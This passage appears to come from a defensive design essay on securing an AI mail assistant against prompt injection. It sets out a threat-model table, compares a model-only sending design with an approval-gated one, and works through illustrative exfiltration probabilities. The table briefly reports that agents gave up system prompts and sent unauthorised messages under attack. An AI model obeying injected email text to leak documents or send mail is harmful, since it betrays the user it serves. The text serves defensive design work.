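For someone designing a mail assistant today, the two positions differ little in practice, because neither gives a reason to leave out the external check. A stronger model also makes that check work better. If the model rarely falls for an injection, the user rarely sees a fraudulent request for approval, and the few that appear are more likely to look odd.

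### The mail assistant's threat model

The assistant must protect the contents of the inbox, the authority to send mail in the user's name and the accuracy of what the user reads. The attacker can send the user any number of emails but has no account on the server and no access to the user's devices. Anyone who already controls the user's mail account is out of scope, because they can read and send the user's mail without the assistant.

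| Assumption | Evidence | Consequence | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| The attacker knows the defence and can retry | Adaptive attacks beat most published defences, and two of four agents gave up their system prompts | Test with repeated adaptive attacks, and limit how many messages from unknown senders the assistant reads | An attacker can write from many addresses and practise on a similar model |
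| The model may obey text with a correct "untrusted" label | Attacks succeeded on ASIDE while its label remained readable | Code outside the model checks every email before it goes out | Misleading summaries, which involve no action to check |
| Untrusted data will influence permitted actions | A false invoice address needs no instruction | Compare new addresses and payment details with the user's own records | False statements from a genuine account |
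| Some information will leak | Cache timing, message sizes and remote images have all revealed private text | Hide login codes from the assistant, separate users' caches and block remote images | Small leaks through emails that the user wanted to send |
| The enforcing software has bugs | All four agents that Pirch and colleagues tested sent unauthorised messages | Keep the gate small, give it separate privileges and refuse anything the policy doesn't mention | Undiscovered bugs, and policies that allow too much |
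| Hardware attacks matter only if the attacker shares or touches the machine | The Rowhammer, Spectre and interposer attacks all needed one or the other | Record who shares the server, and use error correction and an IOMMU where others do | The host's own staff, and new attacks on shared machines |

### Two designs for sending mail

Two versions of the assistant could use the same model. In the first, the model alone decides when to send an email and to whom. In the second, the sending tool accepts only addresses the user has approved. For any other address, ordinary software shows the user the recipient, the text and any attachment, and waits for an answer.

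Suppose a stranger asks for a document, and the model falls for 5 per cent of such attempts. If the attempts are independent, the chance that the document has left the inbox after 25 emails is

1 − 0.95^25 ≈ 0.72

in the first design. In the second, the user also has to approve the stranger's address. If the user wrongly approves one fraudulent request in ten, each attempt succeeds 0.5 per cent of the time, and the chance falls to

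1 − 0.995^25 ≈ 0.12

If the user stops reading the requests and approves half of the fraudulent ones, the rate rises back to about 47 per cent. These rates are invented, but they show that the second design depends heavily on the user's attention.

The burden of approving requests is easy to underestimate. If the assistant sends 20 emails each working day and two go to new addresses, asking about those two means about 500 requests a year. Almost all of them will be genuine, which teaches the user to click "yes". Asking about every email would mean 5,000 requests, and the user would probably pay less attention to each. Pirch and colleagues describe this approval fatigue, along with people's tendency to grant more access than a program needs, as a problem that malicious skills can exploit, but they give no figures for it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* lists human error among the causes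 of two of the eleven real attacks it examines, but that doesn't show how often people approve the wrong request. A developer could measure that rate by mixing simulated attacks with genuine requests in a trial, with the participants' consent.

Good design can reduce the number of approval requests. If the user asked only for a summary, the software can block all outgoing email without asking the user. Once the user refuses a request, the software can stop raising others that come from the same message. Each approval should cover only the exact email on the screen, so that nothing can change between approval and sending. The software also shouldn't add everyone who has ever written to the user to the list of approved addresses, because the stranger would then get onto the list with the first email.

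The second design does little about the false invoice address, because the user may well approve it. It also can't correct a misleading summary or stop the assistant from sending the wrong document to an approved contact.

For most people who let an assistant send mail, answering two questions a day is a reasonable way to keep documents from strangers. If someone only wants summaries, the developer can remove the sending tool, which protects them better without interrupting them. At a sales or support desk, nearly everyone the assistant writes to is new, so requests would be constant and staff would soon stop paying attention to them. There it would make more sense to let the assistant write to anyone but restrict what it can attach or quote.
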